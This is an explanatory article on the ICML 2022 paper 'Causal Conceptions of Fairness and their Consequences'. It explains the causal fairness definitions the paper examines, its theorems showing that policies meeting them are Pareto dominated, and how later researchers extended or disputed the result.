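# How researchers received "Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences"

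## The paper, the definitions it examined and its award

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* is a paper on algorithmic decision-making by Hamed Nilforoshan and Johann Gaebler of Stanford University, who contributed equally, with Ravi Shroff of New York University and Sharad Goel of Harvard. It appeared in July 2022 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading academic conference in the field. They claim that when an institution requires its decisions to satisfy a causal definition of fairness, there is almost always another policy, within the same budget, that every stakeholder in a broad class would prefer. In college admissions, their running example, a policy that meets such a definition yields both fewer graduates and a less diverse class than the college could otherwise have had.

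Causal definitions of fairness depend on cause and effect, whereas older definitions depend only on statistical associations. A policy here is a rule that assigns a person a probability of a positive decision, such as admission to a college, based on what an institution can observe about them. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or gender, that the law or the policy's designer has ruled out as a basis for discrimination.

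### Why hiding race is not enough

Fairness through unawareness, the simplest way to try to keep race out of an algorithm's decisions, means withholding race from the algorithm. Race can still affect the decisions through other information that predicts it. For example, an address often predicts race with fairly high accuracy, as Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*.

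Withholding race can even create a bias. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) imagine an insurer trying to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars, so the insurer charges more for red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, and they end up paying more. An insurer who knows race can correct for this by subtracting the part of the preference for red cars that is associated with race, which leaves a better indicator of aggressive driving. In a linear version of the example, an ordinary regression makes this correction by itself, but only if it includes race as well as colour.

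Another approach is to compare error rates across groups. Equalized odds, for instance, requires that people with the same actual outcome receive a given prediction at the same rate, whatever their group. But anyone who applies such a test treats the recorded outcomes as accurate. Loftus and colleagues note that if the police are quicker to find parole violations among minorities, a predictor can pass the test and still preserve that bias.

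Proponents of causal fairness therefore wanted to write down how race affects a decision. They use a causal model, which consists of a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and an equation for each variable. The equation gives the variable's value from its direct causes and from random noise, which stands for whatever the model leaves out. In the admissions example of Nilforoshan and colleagues, one chain of arrows runs from race to educational opportunity, then to test score, and then to the decision. Opportunity also affects a student's preparation for college, which affects both the test score and the chance of graduating. The committee sees only race and test score, and another arrow runs directly from race to the decision.

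With such a model, a researcher can estimate what would have happened to an applicant had their race been different. Kusner and colleagues describe the calculation in three steps. The researcher first infers the likely noise terms from what is known about the applicant. A student who scored well despite poor schooling, for example, probably had a favourable value for at least one of them. The researcher then replaces the equation for race with a fixed value, and finally runs the equations again with the same noise terms to get the new opportunities, score and decision. The result depends on equations that nobody can fully check. Loftus and colleagues explain that two models can predict the same outcome for every experiment and still differ on what would have happened to a particular person.

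One can also keep race unchanged and vary the decision. A potential outcome is what would happen to a person under a given decision. Let $Y(1)$ be whether an applicant would graduate if admitted, and $Y(0)$ whether the same applicant would graduate if rejected. A rejected applicant may still graduate from another school. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same applicant.

Nilforoshan and colleagues sort the causal definitions of fairness into two families, according to whether the hypothetical change is to the decision or to a person's race.

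### Equal treatment for people with the same potential outcomes

In the formulas below, $A$ is the protected attribute, $D$ is the decision (1 for admission, 0 for rejection), $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and whatever follows the vertical bar is held constant.

Counterfactual predictive parity requires

$$Y(1) \perp A \mid D = 0.$$

Among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated had the college admitted them must be the same in every racial group.

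Counterfactual equalized odds requires

$$D \perp A \mid Y(1).$$

One definition the paper examined requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.

Both definitions come from *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* by Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), who were working on risk scores like those child-welfare agencies use to decide which calls to investigate. They worried that past help distorts recorded outcomes. Suppose a model predicts perfectly which students will fail an exam without a tutor, tutoring always works, and the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Some boys whom the model flagged will then pass, so it appears to raise more false alarms about boys, although it made no mistakes. In a simulation of 100,000 cases, Coston and colleagues took a model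 that served two groups equally well and applied a standard method for equalizing observed error rates. A measure of how badly the model underrates people who would come to harm without help rose from 0.50 for both groups to 0.64 for the group that had received less help and 0.58 for the other.

In their wording, Coston and colleagues constrain predictions, which a human may then act on, while Nilforoshan and colleagues constrain the decisions themselves. Coston and colleagues also condition on the outcome without intervention, $Y(0)$. Nilforoshan and colleagues instead use $Y(1)$, which suits a college that wants to know how an applicant would fare if admitted, and they state that their results carry over to the structurally similar variants.

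Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, who were among the developers of counterfactual equalized odds, gave a method for building predictors that satisfy it in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020). They aimed for an approximate version, in which the designer chooses how large a gap in error rates to tolerate, because satisfying the definition exactly might in some cases make the tool too inaccurate to be useful.

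The last member of the family is conditional principal fairness:

$$D \perp A \mid Y(0), Y(1), W.$$

Here $W$ is a chosen subset of what the institution observes. Applicants are similar if they have the same potential outcomes and the same value of $W$, and the condition requires the institution to admit similar applicants at the same rate across groups. Without $W$, the condition is plain principal fairness. Imai and Jiang (2020) proposed it in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, arguing that a decision-maker should not discriminate among people whom the decision would affect in the same way.

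They illustrate the idea with a judge who detains or releases people awaiting trial. "Safe" defendants would commit no new crime either way and "dangerous" ones would commit one either way. "Preventable" defendants would offend only if released, and a "backlash" type only if detained. In their invented figures the judge detains each type at the same rate in both groups:

| Type of defendant | Group A, detained | Group B, detained |
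|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Preventable | 70 of 140 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Backlash | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Safe | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Would offend if released (dangerous and preventable together) | 190 of 290 (66%) | 160 of 260 (62%) |

Principal fairness and counterfactual equalized odds belong to the same family of definitions, but a policy can satisfy one and violate the other. The judge's decisions satisfy principal fairness but, as the last row shows, violate Coston and colleagues' form of counterfactual equalized odds. This is because that form pools dangerous and preventable defendants, and group A has proportionally more dangerous defendants.

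### Limits on the effect of race

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced, imagines the same person with a different protected attribute. Nilforoshan and colleagues write it as

$$E[D(a') \mid X] = E[D \mid X],$$

where $X$ is everything the institution observes and $D(a')$ is the decision the person would have received had their attribute been $a'$. Take all applicants of one race with one test score. The proportion whom the college admits must equal the proportion it would have admitted had their race been different, with all the knock-on changes to schooling and scores that the causal model implies. Kusner and colleagues point to an easy way of complying: base the decision only on things that the protected attribute does not affect. In the admissions example the test score is not one of them.

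Many people would find that too strict, since it treats every influence of race as illegitimate. Path-specific fairness applies the same requirement only to chosen causal paths:

$$E[D_{\Pi,A,a'} \mid W] = E[D \mid W].$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for the paths that someone has judged unfair. Suppose an admissions committee objects to the path from race through opportunity to test score because it reflects access to test coaching, but accepts the influence of race through real preparation for college. To test its policy, the committee leaves each applicant's recorded race and preparation unchanged. It recalculates only the test score, as if the applicant had had the opportunities typical of another race, with their own noise term unchanged, and then applies the policy to the new score. The policy meets the condition if the average chance of admission among applicants who share $W$ does not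 change. If $\Pi$ contains every path from race to the decision and $W$ is everything observed, the condition is the same as counterfactual fairness.

In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) defined discrimination as an effect along disallowed causal paths, and they acknowledged Zhang, Wu and Wu's work as the closest to theirs. They cited a 1996 US appeals court ruling that the central question in an employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, sex or age "and everything else had been the same". In causal terms, this means changing the employee's sex along the direct path to the decision while leaving the résumé as it is. Which other paths are unfair depends on the setting. For example, a physical fitness test may be a fair path from gender to a hiring decision on a building site but an unfair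 one at an accounting firm.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, developed a version for individual decisions. (Later authors usually cite the paper as published in 2019, under Chiappa's name alone.) When an unfair path has affected some information, they remove the part that came through that path and keep the rest, rather than discarding all of it. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted about 44% of men and 35% of women, although individual departments admitted men and women at about the same rate. Women had applied more often to the selective departments. Researchers disagree about whether this effect of gender through choice of department is unfair, and a causal model can make the disagreement precise but cannot settle it. Chiappa and Gillam regard the effect as not unfair. Loftus and colleagues think one could still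 call the result unfair, since socialization steers women toward some fields and they did not choose the society they grew up in.

A policy can satisfy a definition from either family while violating one from the other. Imai and Jiang describe a population in which one group tends to score higher on a measure unrelated to anyone's potential outcomes. A policy with a cut-off of 0.8 for that group and 0.4 for the other selects 36% of each. It satisfies principal fairness but violates counterfactual fairness, because a person who switched groups would face a different cut-off. A single cut-off of 0.4 satisfies counterfactual fairness but violates principal fairness, because it selects 84% of the higher-scoring group and 36% of the other.

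Some proponents of the first family rejected the second. Coston and colleagues describe a girl at risk of failing because parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. An algorithm that treats her as though she had been male all along may classify her as not needing a tutor, even though the discrimination is why she needs one. It is also conceptually hard to say what changing a person's race would mean, as Nilforoshan and colleagues concede. They suggest that researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by studying a change in the race that a decision-maker perceives, for instance by altering the name on a job application.

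### The award

ICML lists the paper among its Outstanding Papers for 2022. Accounts differ on whether 10 or 15 papers won that year. According to a correction in AIhub's news item of 21 July, *Congratulations to the #ICML2022 outstanding paper award winners* (2022), a bug on the ICML website at first showed 15 winners, and the site later cut the list to 10. ICML's list has 10 Outstanding Papers and 5 runners-up, so the bug probably showed the runners-up as winners. According to NYU Steinhardt's *Dr. Ravi Shroff Wins Outstanding Paper Award*, less than 1% of accepted papers received an award.

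ICML's list of winners includes their abstracts but no reasons for choosing them. AIhub quotes only the general criterion, that winners be "strong representatives of solid theoretical and empirical work in the field". The award is good evidence that the conference's judges thought highly of the work, but poor evidence of later agreement, because other researchers had had little time to respond. The winners were public by 21 July, the day the authors gave their talk and presented their poster. The award also does not show whether the people who devised the five definitions accept the paper's way of testing them.

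The TWIML AI podcast covered the paper within weeks. Its episode *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences with Sharad Goel*, released on 8 August 2022, was the last in the show's coverage of the conference. Goel discussed the two families of definitions, why policies built on them turn out suboptimal, and how statisticians and economists handle causality differently from computer scientists.

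## The authors' case that causal fairness rules leave everyone worse off

The argument is designed to work even if members of an admissions committee disagree about how much diversity is worth. If one policy produces both more graduates and a more diverse class than another, then everyone who wants more graduates and does not object to diversity should prefer it, however they would trade one for the other. Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that causal definitions of fairness almost always prevent such an improvement. Earlier impossibility results showed that definitions of fairness conflict with each other, whereas this argument concerns a conflict between a definition and the outcomes people want from decisions.

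### The admissions example

The authors simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that can admit half of them (the budget, $b = 1/2$). A third of the applicants belong to a target group that has had fewer educational opportunities. Under the simulation's equations, test scores average 51 in the target group and 60 in the other. An applicant whose preparation is average for the target group has a 50% chance of graduating if admitted and 38% if rejected. An applicant whose preparation is average for the other group has a 73% chance if admitted and 62% if rejected.

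Each committee member values the admission of an applicant with observed features $x$ (here race and test score) by a utility function:

$$u(x) = E[Y(1) \mid X = x] + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{applicant is in the target group}].$$

The first term is the applicant's chance of graduating if admitted. The second is a bonus, $\lambda$, for applicants from the target group. Members may choose different values of $\lambda$, as long as none is negative. A member with $\lambda = 0$ cares only about graduation. At $\lambda = 1/4$, the value the authors used to compute policies, admitting one more student from the target group is worth as much as a quarter of an additional graduate.

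A policy $d$ gives each applicant a probability of admission $d(x)$, and a member values the policy at $E[d(X) \cdot u(X)]$. The policy is Pareto dominated if some other policy within the budget is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. It is strongly Pareto dominated if some other policy within the budget is better for every member. The Pareto frontier consists of the policies that no other policy within the budget dominates.

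Every policy on the frontier has a cut-off for each group and admits only the applicants above it. Suppose the college admits a target-group applicant with a 40% chance of graduating and rejects another with a 70% chance. Swapping them leaves diversity unchanged and raises the expected number of graduates by 0.3, so every member approves. The college can repeat such swaps until no rejected applicant has a better chance of graduating than an admitted applicant from the same group. The cut-offs for the two groups may differ, because a larger $\lambda$ justifies a lower one for the target group. Once the college has filled its places, the members can disagree only about the size of this difference.

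A definition of fairness usually permits many policies, some of them very bad, so the authors judged each definition by the permitted policy with the highest utility. They found that policy using linear programming, a standard optimization method, then plotted the number of target-group students each policy admits against the number of graduates. Each of these policies fell short of the frontier, meaning the college could have chosen another policy with more graduates and more diversity. The gap was widest for counterfactual fairness and for path-specific fairness, which the authors applied to the path from race through opportunity to test score. Under either definition, the college could do no better than a lottery that gave every applicant a 50% chance.

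### Why the result is not a quirk of the example

The result of a single simulation could depend on the numbers its designers chose, so the authors also prove a more general result, Theorem 1. It applies to any set of utility functions that agree on whether admitting a given applicant is good or bad and on how applicants rank within each group. The members of the admissions committee meet both conditions, since they disagree only about the bonus. Utility must also have a density, which rules out cases where a sizeable share of applicants have exactly the same utility. (With many such ties, a college may be able to satisfy a fairness definition by choosing among tied applicants, without losing any utility.) Finally, it must be possible for each group to contain someone worth admitting.

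Under these conditions, for almost every joint distribution of applicants' features and potential outcomes, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds is strongly Pareto dominated. The authors prove the same for conditional principal fairness and path-specific fairness, under some further assumptions about $W$, the subset of features those definitions condition on. For instance, $W$ must take only finitely many values, and people from every group must be able to share a value.

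"Almost every" has a precise meaning here, which Nilforoshan and colleagues explain in their talk slides using a test with three possible scores (low, medium and high). A distribution of scores is three probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, and all such triples form a triangle. A property holds for almost every distribution if the exceptions take up none of the triangle's area, as with scattered points or a line. A point picked at random from the triangle has zero probability of being an exception, though exceptions may exist. With more combinations of features and outcomes, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape called a simplex, and volume replaces area.

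When scores can take any value, the space of distributions has infinitely many dimensions, and no measure of volume there keeps all the usual properties, so mathematicians use a concept called prevalence instead. The authors pick a finite number of directions in which to alter a distribution. They prove that, from any starting distribution, the alterations that lead to an exception have zero volume among all alterations in those directions. The proof does not show whether real populations resemble distributions picked at random.

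In the proof for counterfactual equalized odds, an efficient policy for two groups has two cut-offs. The definition requires both groups to have the same admission rate among applicants who would graduate if admitted, so choosing one cut-off determines the other. The budget then determines both, leaving at most one efficient policy. To satisfy the definition, that policy must also admit the same share of each group's applicants who would *not* graduate.

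Suppose this policy happens to admit equal shares of the applicants who would not graduate from each group. If a few of these applicants in one group moved from just below the cut-off to just above it, and the same number in the other group moved the opposite way, the college would still fill exactly its places. The applicants who would graduate would also be unchanged, so the same policy would still be the only candidate. But it would now admit unequal shares of those who would not graduate. Almost any small change of this kind upsets the balance, which is why the exceptions have no volume.

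This argument depends little on causation. The authors prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, which uses recorded outcomes. A definition fails because it imposes more conditions than the college has cut-offs to adjust.

Theorem 1 does not apply to counterfactual predictive parity, for the same reason. The definition adds only one condition, that rejected applicants would have graduated at the same rate in each group, and the budget adds another. Two cut-offs can sometimes meet both, so a policy on the frontier may satisfy the definition. Proposition 2 shows that in one common case, every policy that satisfies the definition is strongly Pareto dominated. In this case there are two groups, the target group has the lower average chance of graduating, and the chances within each group follow a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

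An efficient policy never sets a higher cut-off for the target group than for the other group. But with an equal or lower cut-off, rejected applicants from the target group have worse prospects on average than other rejected applicants. To equalize these averages, as the definition requires, the college would have to raise the cut-off for the group it wants to help.

### How counterfactual fairness can force a lottery

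Theorem 2 explains the lottery in the simulation. It concerns path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, when $W$ is everything the college observes. The argument is easiest to follow when the number of possible feature combinations is finite.

Take the kind of applicant with the highest probability of admission, and call their features $x^*$. Suppose this is a majority-group student with a high score, whom the college admits with probability 90%. The definition requires this probability to stay the same if the student's race changes along the paths judged unfair. The student's score might then have been high, medium or low, because two students with the same race and score can differ in ways the college does not see. The 90% must therefore equal an average over minority-group students with those scores:

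$$d(x^*) = \sum_{x \text{ in the other group}} d(x) \cdot \Pr(X_{\Pi,A,a'} = x \mid X = x^*).$$

Here $X_{\Pi,A,a'}$ stands for the features the student would have had after the change. Because the maximum probability of admission is 90%, an average of these probabilities can equal 90% only if every probability with nonzero weight is 90%. So if every score was possible after the change, the college must admit every minority-group student with probability 90%, whatever their score.

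A majority-group student with a low score must also have a probability of admission equal to an average over minority-group students, all of whom have a 90% chance. So that student has a 90% chance too, as does everyone else. But there are places for only half the applicants, so everyone's chance must fall to 50%.

The full theorem allows for features that race does not affect. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age had no causal connection with race, it could admit people by age but would still have to ignore their test scores. In general, the policy can depend only on features that a change of race along the chosen paths does not alter, provided that people who share those features could have had any values of the other features after the change. (This proviso fails if, for example, changing race shifts every score by the same amount.) Kusner and colleagues had offered decisions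 based on unaffected features as an easy way to comply with counterfactual fairness, but under the conditions of Theorem 2 they are the only way for a college that decides from observed features.

This result is the most damaging to counterfactual fairness because it does not depend on anyone's utility function. Supporters who reject the authors' account of what committees want must still explain why a college should ignore everything it knows about applicants' preparation. Theorem 2 does not apply to versions of path-specific fairness that do not condition on all observed variables, such as Nabi and Shpitser's.

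### The alternative: choose by consequences

The authors would drop the constraint and put the goal into the utility function. A college that values diversity should say how much, then choose the policy with the best expected results. They call this approach consequentialist. The college still needs causal reasoning to predict how an applicant would fare if admitted, but it no longer has to imagine the applicant with a different race. The authors acknowledge that it is hard to estimate the effects of decisions and to find out what people prefer.

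They cite *Learning to be Fair* (2021), by Alex Chohlas-Wood, Goel and others, which deals with the second difficulty. Its example is a programme that gives people rides to court. A policymaker picks a point on the frontier between total court appearances and the number of rides for a target group. That choice reveals the policymaker's $\lambda$, so nobody has to name a number in advance. In a survey, Democrats and Republicans both preferred on average to give about half the rides to Black clients, although opinions within each party varied widely. Democrats more often wanted to give Black clients more than a proportional share. Such a survey can inform a choice among efficient policies, but someone still has to decide whose preferences count.

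The authors have stated their conclusion more strongly in public than their theorems support. In a thread about the paper, Nilforoshan called the causal turn in fairness research "harmful" to common policy goals. The slides by Nilforoshan and colleagues open with the claim that causal definitions "can harm" the groups they were meant to protect, and end with "perversely harming" them. The theorems show only that a better policy exists, as measured by a certain class of utility functions, not that the target group would gain if the college simply abandoned the definition.

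In the admissions example, the lottery admits half the applicants in the target group. A college that cared only about graduation would require the same minimum chance of graduating from both groups, and fewer than half of the target group would meet it. Moving from the lottery to that policy would therefore make the class less diverse. The target group benefits only if the college then sets a low enough cut-off for that group.

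### The longer paper of 2023

The authors developed the argument in a 117-page journal article, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023). It combines the conference paper with the article's first version, a critique by Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) of non-causal approaches such as hiding race from an algorithm or equalizing its error rates. The 2023 version keeps both theorems and proves Proposition 2 under weaker conditions. Its abstract says that the definitions "typically" lead to dominated policies, where the conference abstract said "almost always", but its introduction still uses the stronger phrase.

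The new admissions simulation has one million applicants and places for a quarter of them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues map all the policies that each definition permits, rather than plotting only the best one. None of the five resulting regions touches the frontier, so the earlier result did not depend on setting $\lambda$ at 1/4.

They also add a medical example, with no limit on how many people can be screened and much less room for disagreement. Using survey data on about 15,000 US adults, they estimate each person's risk of diabetes. If doctors followed a recommendation to screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. They could screen 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for White Americans. But they would then miss some Asian Americans at fairly high risk and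 test some White Americans who are unlikely to benefit. Equal rates are a poor guide here because a good screening decision depends on whether the patient's own risk is above the threshold, not on how risk is spread across the group.

A second medical case uses synthetic records that closely mirror those of about 48,600 hospital patients. A care programme has room for 2% of them, and the aim is to enrol patients who will have high medical costs. The authors compared two ways of filling the places:

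| Enrolment rule | High-cost patients enrolled | Black patients enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted risk of high costs | 758 | 205 |
| Equal false negative rates across races | 747 | 113 |

The second rule requires the programme to miss the same share of high-cost patients in each group. Under this rule the programme enrolled only 11 fewer high-cost patients, but the number of Black patients fell by almost half. Among women aged 25 to 34, however, it enrolled more Black patients than the rule based on risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that even for this group, nobody has given a reason to choose that policy over others on the frontier. The case is closer to real decisions than the admissions simulation, but it tests an ordinary error-rate rule, not a causal one.

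Cost is also a poor measure of need. Among patients with the same predicted costs, Black patients were more likely to have five or more chronic conditions, probably because they had worse access to care. The authors suggest choosing patients by how much the programme would improve their health. A utility function can be biased too, so the consequentialist approach depends on choosing a good outcome to measure.

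Corbett-Davies and colleagues concede more on matters of principle in the longer paper. They accept that one might favour a fair process for its own sake, or because it builds trust and so leads to better results later, and that the benefits of ignoring race may sometimes outweigh the drawbacks. They also note that in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, so a US college could not openly adopt a separate cut-off for each racial group. In their theorems, a policy counts as feasible if it stays within the budget, whether or not it is legal.

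Corbett-Davies and colleagues also clarify which definitions Theorem 1 covers. The conference paper included counterfactual fairness, but they point out that the theorem's conditions cannot hold when $W$ is everything the college observes, as in counterfactual fairness, because people of different races then never share a value of $W$. The case against that definition therefore rests on Theorem 2. Both theorems also concern exact equality. The authors believe that the spirit of their critique extends to approximate versions, such as the one Mishler and colleagues proposed, but they do not prove it.

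Theorem 1 also leaves a gap in the admissions example, because it treats the utility of admitting an applicant as a fixed function of the applicant's features. In the example, utility includes the chance of graduating, which changes whenever the relationship between test scores and graduation changes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe extending the theorem to utilities that depend on outcomes as an open problem. They expect the extension to hold, and they prove a version of it for counterfactual equalized odds, with two groups whose chances of graduating follow beta distributions.

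## How later researchers used or answered the paper

Few researchers have answered the paper directly. The main papers that build on it accept its result, then either look for another way to make decisions fair or measure what is lost by requiring causal fairness. The most serious objection to its test comes from one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, in a note that does not cite the paper.

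### Putting fairness into the utility function

Nilforoshan and colleagues treated the size of the diversity bonus, $\lambda$, as an arbitrary constant for each college to choose. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2026), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, propose a principle for choosing it. (Their first version dates from 2023.)

They agree that constraints on policies can backfire, and give their own example. An admissions officer prefers one group and doesn't care about ability, so someone imposes equalized odds, which requires that applicants of equal ability have equal chances of admission, whatever their group. Ability varies more in the group the officer dislikes, so applicants of middling ability are more likely to come from the favoured group. The policy that best serves the officer's prejudice while satisfying equalized odds is then to admit only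 middling applicants and reject both the most and the least able.

Jørgensen and colleagues would correct the utility function instead, then choose whichever policy maximizes it. Their condition is that the decision-maker must have no incentive to work out a person's protected attribute. They define this with a concept from decision theory, value of information. The protected attribute $S$ has value of information, for someone who already knows $M$, if

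$$\max_{\text{policies using } M \text{ and } S} E[U] \; > \; \max_{\text{policies using } M} E[U],$$

where $U$ is the utility. In other words, learning $S$ as well would make a better result possible.

They use what they call essential features for $M$. These are features that would be a legitimate basis for a decision even if they turned out to be strongly correlated with the protected attribute. The decision-maker doesn't have to be able to observe them. A utility function passes if someone who knew the essential features would gain nothing by also learning the protected attribute.

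Suppose an employer wants to maximize the number of satisfied customers, which depends on the quality of workers' output and the hours they work. People who take parental leave work fewer hours, so the employer gains by predicting from applications who will take it. If quality is the essential feature, this utility function fails. The employer can repair it by comparing each worker's hours with the average for people who take the same leave. Counterfactual fairness would not reveal the problem, because future leave has no effect on the application. With leave as the protected attribute, every policy based on the application satisfies the definition.

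The same method can correct a biased measure of success, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues had acknowledged as a problem for their own approach. Suppose a hospital tries to hire the people who will later get the highest performance ratings, and those ratings combine patients' recovery rates with the opinions of colleagues who are biased against one group. If recovery rate is the only essential feature, the hospital must remove the bias from the ratings before using them.

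Jørgensen and colleagues then simulate admissions to a university's mathematics department, with 100,000 applicants and places for half of them. About a third of the applicants belong to a disadvantaged minority. The department sees each applicant's group, test score and résumé score. The original utility function counts only graduates, and the modified one includes a bonus for minority applicants, chosen so that someone who knew the test scores would gain nothing by also learning the group.

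| | Original utility | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Students who graduate | 25,670 | 25,573 |
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority students who graduate | 5,067 | 5,461 |

The department admits 2,057 more minority students and produces 97 fewer graduates, or about one fewer for every 21 extra minority students. Both policies are on the Pareto frontier because each maximizes a utility function of the kind Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend. The bonus is 0.07 of a graduate per minority student, compared with the 0.25 Nilforoshan and colleagues used for a different simulated population.

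The size of the bonus still depends on which features are judged essential. If graduation itself is the essential feature, the original utility function already passes and there is no bonus. Jørgensen and colleagues reject that choice because it may seem unfair if the department has no résumé scores. Minority applicants graduate less often than others with the same test score, so the department would set them a higher cut-off.

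A third choice would be to treat both the test score and the résumé score as essential. Among applicants with the same two scores, minority applicants are more likely to graduate, so the same reasoning would call for a bonus for the majority. The choice of essential features can therefore change which group gets the bonus, as well as its size. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that such choices ultimately rest on human intuition, and compare them to deciding which causal paths are unfair.

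They also tried the method on real data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. They treated the seriousness of the charge (misdemeanour or felony) as the only essential feature. The correction lowered the average predicted risk for African-American defendants from 0.56 to 0.44 and left the average for white defendants at 0.43. A standard measure of prediction error rose from 0.205 to 0.215, compared with 0.250 for giving everyone the same prediction. Someone who also considered prior offences essential would probably make a smaller correction.

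In *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference*, Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023) reuse the original admissions example to argue for a measure they call "no-worse-off". They compare each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with what the rate would be if the college did not exist, so that the college is held responsible only for the effects of its own decisions. Many policies on the Pareto frontier get a perfect score. The measure therefore avoids the objection from Pareto dominance, but it gives a college little help in deciding how many graduates to give up for diversity.

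Enouen and colleagues summarize the earlier result too broadly when they describe it as known that none of the five causal definitions achieves Pareto optimal policies. This is true of the admissions example, but Theorem 1 allows for exceptions and does not cover counterfactual predictive parity.

### What each causal path costs

In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, a paper for the 2025 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) aimed to measure how much utility is lost when causal fairness is enforced. They write that research on causal fairness had largely ignored the tension between fairness and utility, and name Nilforoshan and colleagues among the few exceptions.

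They summarize the theorem as showing that, for a policy that satisfies a causal definition, one can almost always find another with higher utility and the same gap between groups in average decisions. Theorem 1 includes no condition about the gap, and in the admissions example the better policies change the gap by admitting more of the target group. The summary does fit the swaps within a group, which leave each group's admission rate unchanged.

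Plečko and Bareinboim have a legal reason for wanting to know how much accuracy an employer would lose by blocking each path from the protected attribute to the prediction, and how much the gap between groups would shrink. Under US employment law, an employer may sometimes use information that correlates with race or sex if it matters enough to the business. Knowing both amounts helps in applying such a rule.

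They illustrate the calculation with a linear model. For concreteness, let $X$ be gender (0 or 1, equally likely), $W$ work experience and $Y$ salary. With every coefficient set to 1,

$$W = X + \varepsilon_W, \qquad Y = X + W + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where the noise terms are independent with mean zero, and $\varepsilon_W$ has variance 1. Gender affects salary directly and also through experience. The most accurate prediction is $X + W$, which differs by 2 on average between the groups.

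To remove the direct effect, the employer predicts $W$ alone. The gap falls to 1, and the mean squared error rises by $E[X^2] = 0.5$. To remove the indirect effect as well, the employer must also stop using $W$, and predicts 0 for everyone. The gap disappears, and the error is now above its minimum by

$$E[(X+W)^2] = E[(2X+\varepsilon_W)^2] = 2 + 1 = 3.$$

The second step therefore reduces accuracy by 2.5, five times as much as the first, for an equal reduction in the gap. The paper's printed formula gives 2.0 because the appendix calculates the average of $X$ times $W$ as though the two were independent, which halves one term. The printed formulas for the ratio of gap reduction to lost accuracy are also wrong. In this case they give 1 for the direct path and 0.25 for the indirect one, but the correct values are 2 and 0.4. Under both the printed and corrected formulas, blocking the direct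 path loses less accuracy for the same reduction in the gap.

The costs also depend on which path the employer blocks first:

| Order | Cost of removing the direct effect | Cost of removing the indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect first | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Indirect effect first | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Plečko and Bareinboim deal with this by averaging over all possible orders. They show that the average equals the Shapley value, a standard game theory method for dividing a joint cost among those who contribute to it.

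Part of the total increase in error comes from how strictly they define a fair prediction. They require the effect along each path to be zero separately, which rules out any use of experience. Kusner and colleagues would allow the employer to predict $W - X$, the part of experience that gender does not affect, as in their example of the red cars. That prediction also has no gap between groups, but its error is 2 above the minimum instead of 3.

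In US Census data from 2018, Plečko and Bareinboim found that removing the indirect effect of gender on predicted salary reduced accuracy the most, while removing the direct effect reduced the gap most per unit of accuracy lost. In the COMPAS data, removing the direct effect of race barely reduced accuracy. They conclude from these and a third dataset, on credit, that fairness and utility are "almost always in tension". Their conclusion is based on three datasets, whereas "almost every" in Theorem 1 is a mathematical statement about all possible distributions.

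Plečko and Bareinboim describe a tradeoff in which a decision-maker gives up accuracy to narrow the gap between groups, whereas Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that a college that adopts a causal definition ends up with both fewer graduates and less diversity than it could have had. This second result is a reason to look for a better policy before accepting the losses in accuracy that Plečko and Bareinboim calculate.

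### Silva's account of what counterfactual fairness is for

Ricardo Silva of University College London co-authored the paper that introduced counterfactual fairness. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), Silva mainly disputes a 2023 paper in which Lucas Rosenblatt and Teal Witter claimed that counterfactual fairness is basically the same as demographic parity, which requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. Silva also answers two other papers on causal fairness. The note does not cite Nilforoshan and colleagues and is not a reply to them, but much of it applies to their argument.

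Silva treats counterfactual fairness as a filter on the information that a predictor may use. It does not determine the predictor's objective or how anyone should use the prediction. Both a coin toss and the most accurate predictor built from the permitted information satisfy the definition. Silva writes that anyone who expects the definition by itself to produce Pareto optimality has "seriously misunderstood it".

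Silva distinguishes predictions from decisions. A college might predict each applicant's first-year average using only the permitted information. It could then allocate places by a separate rule, such as one that guarantees a minimum number to students from a particular background. The definition was never meant to govern this allocation, which, unlike the individual predictions, involves all the applicants together because a place given to one is unavailable to another.

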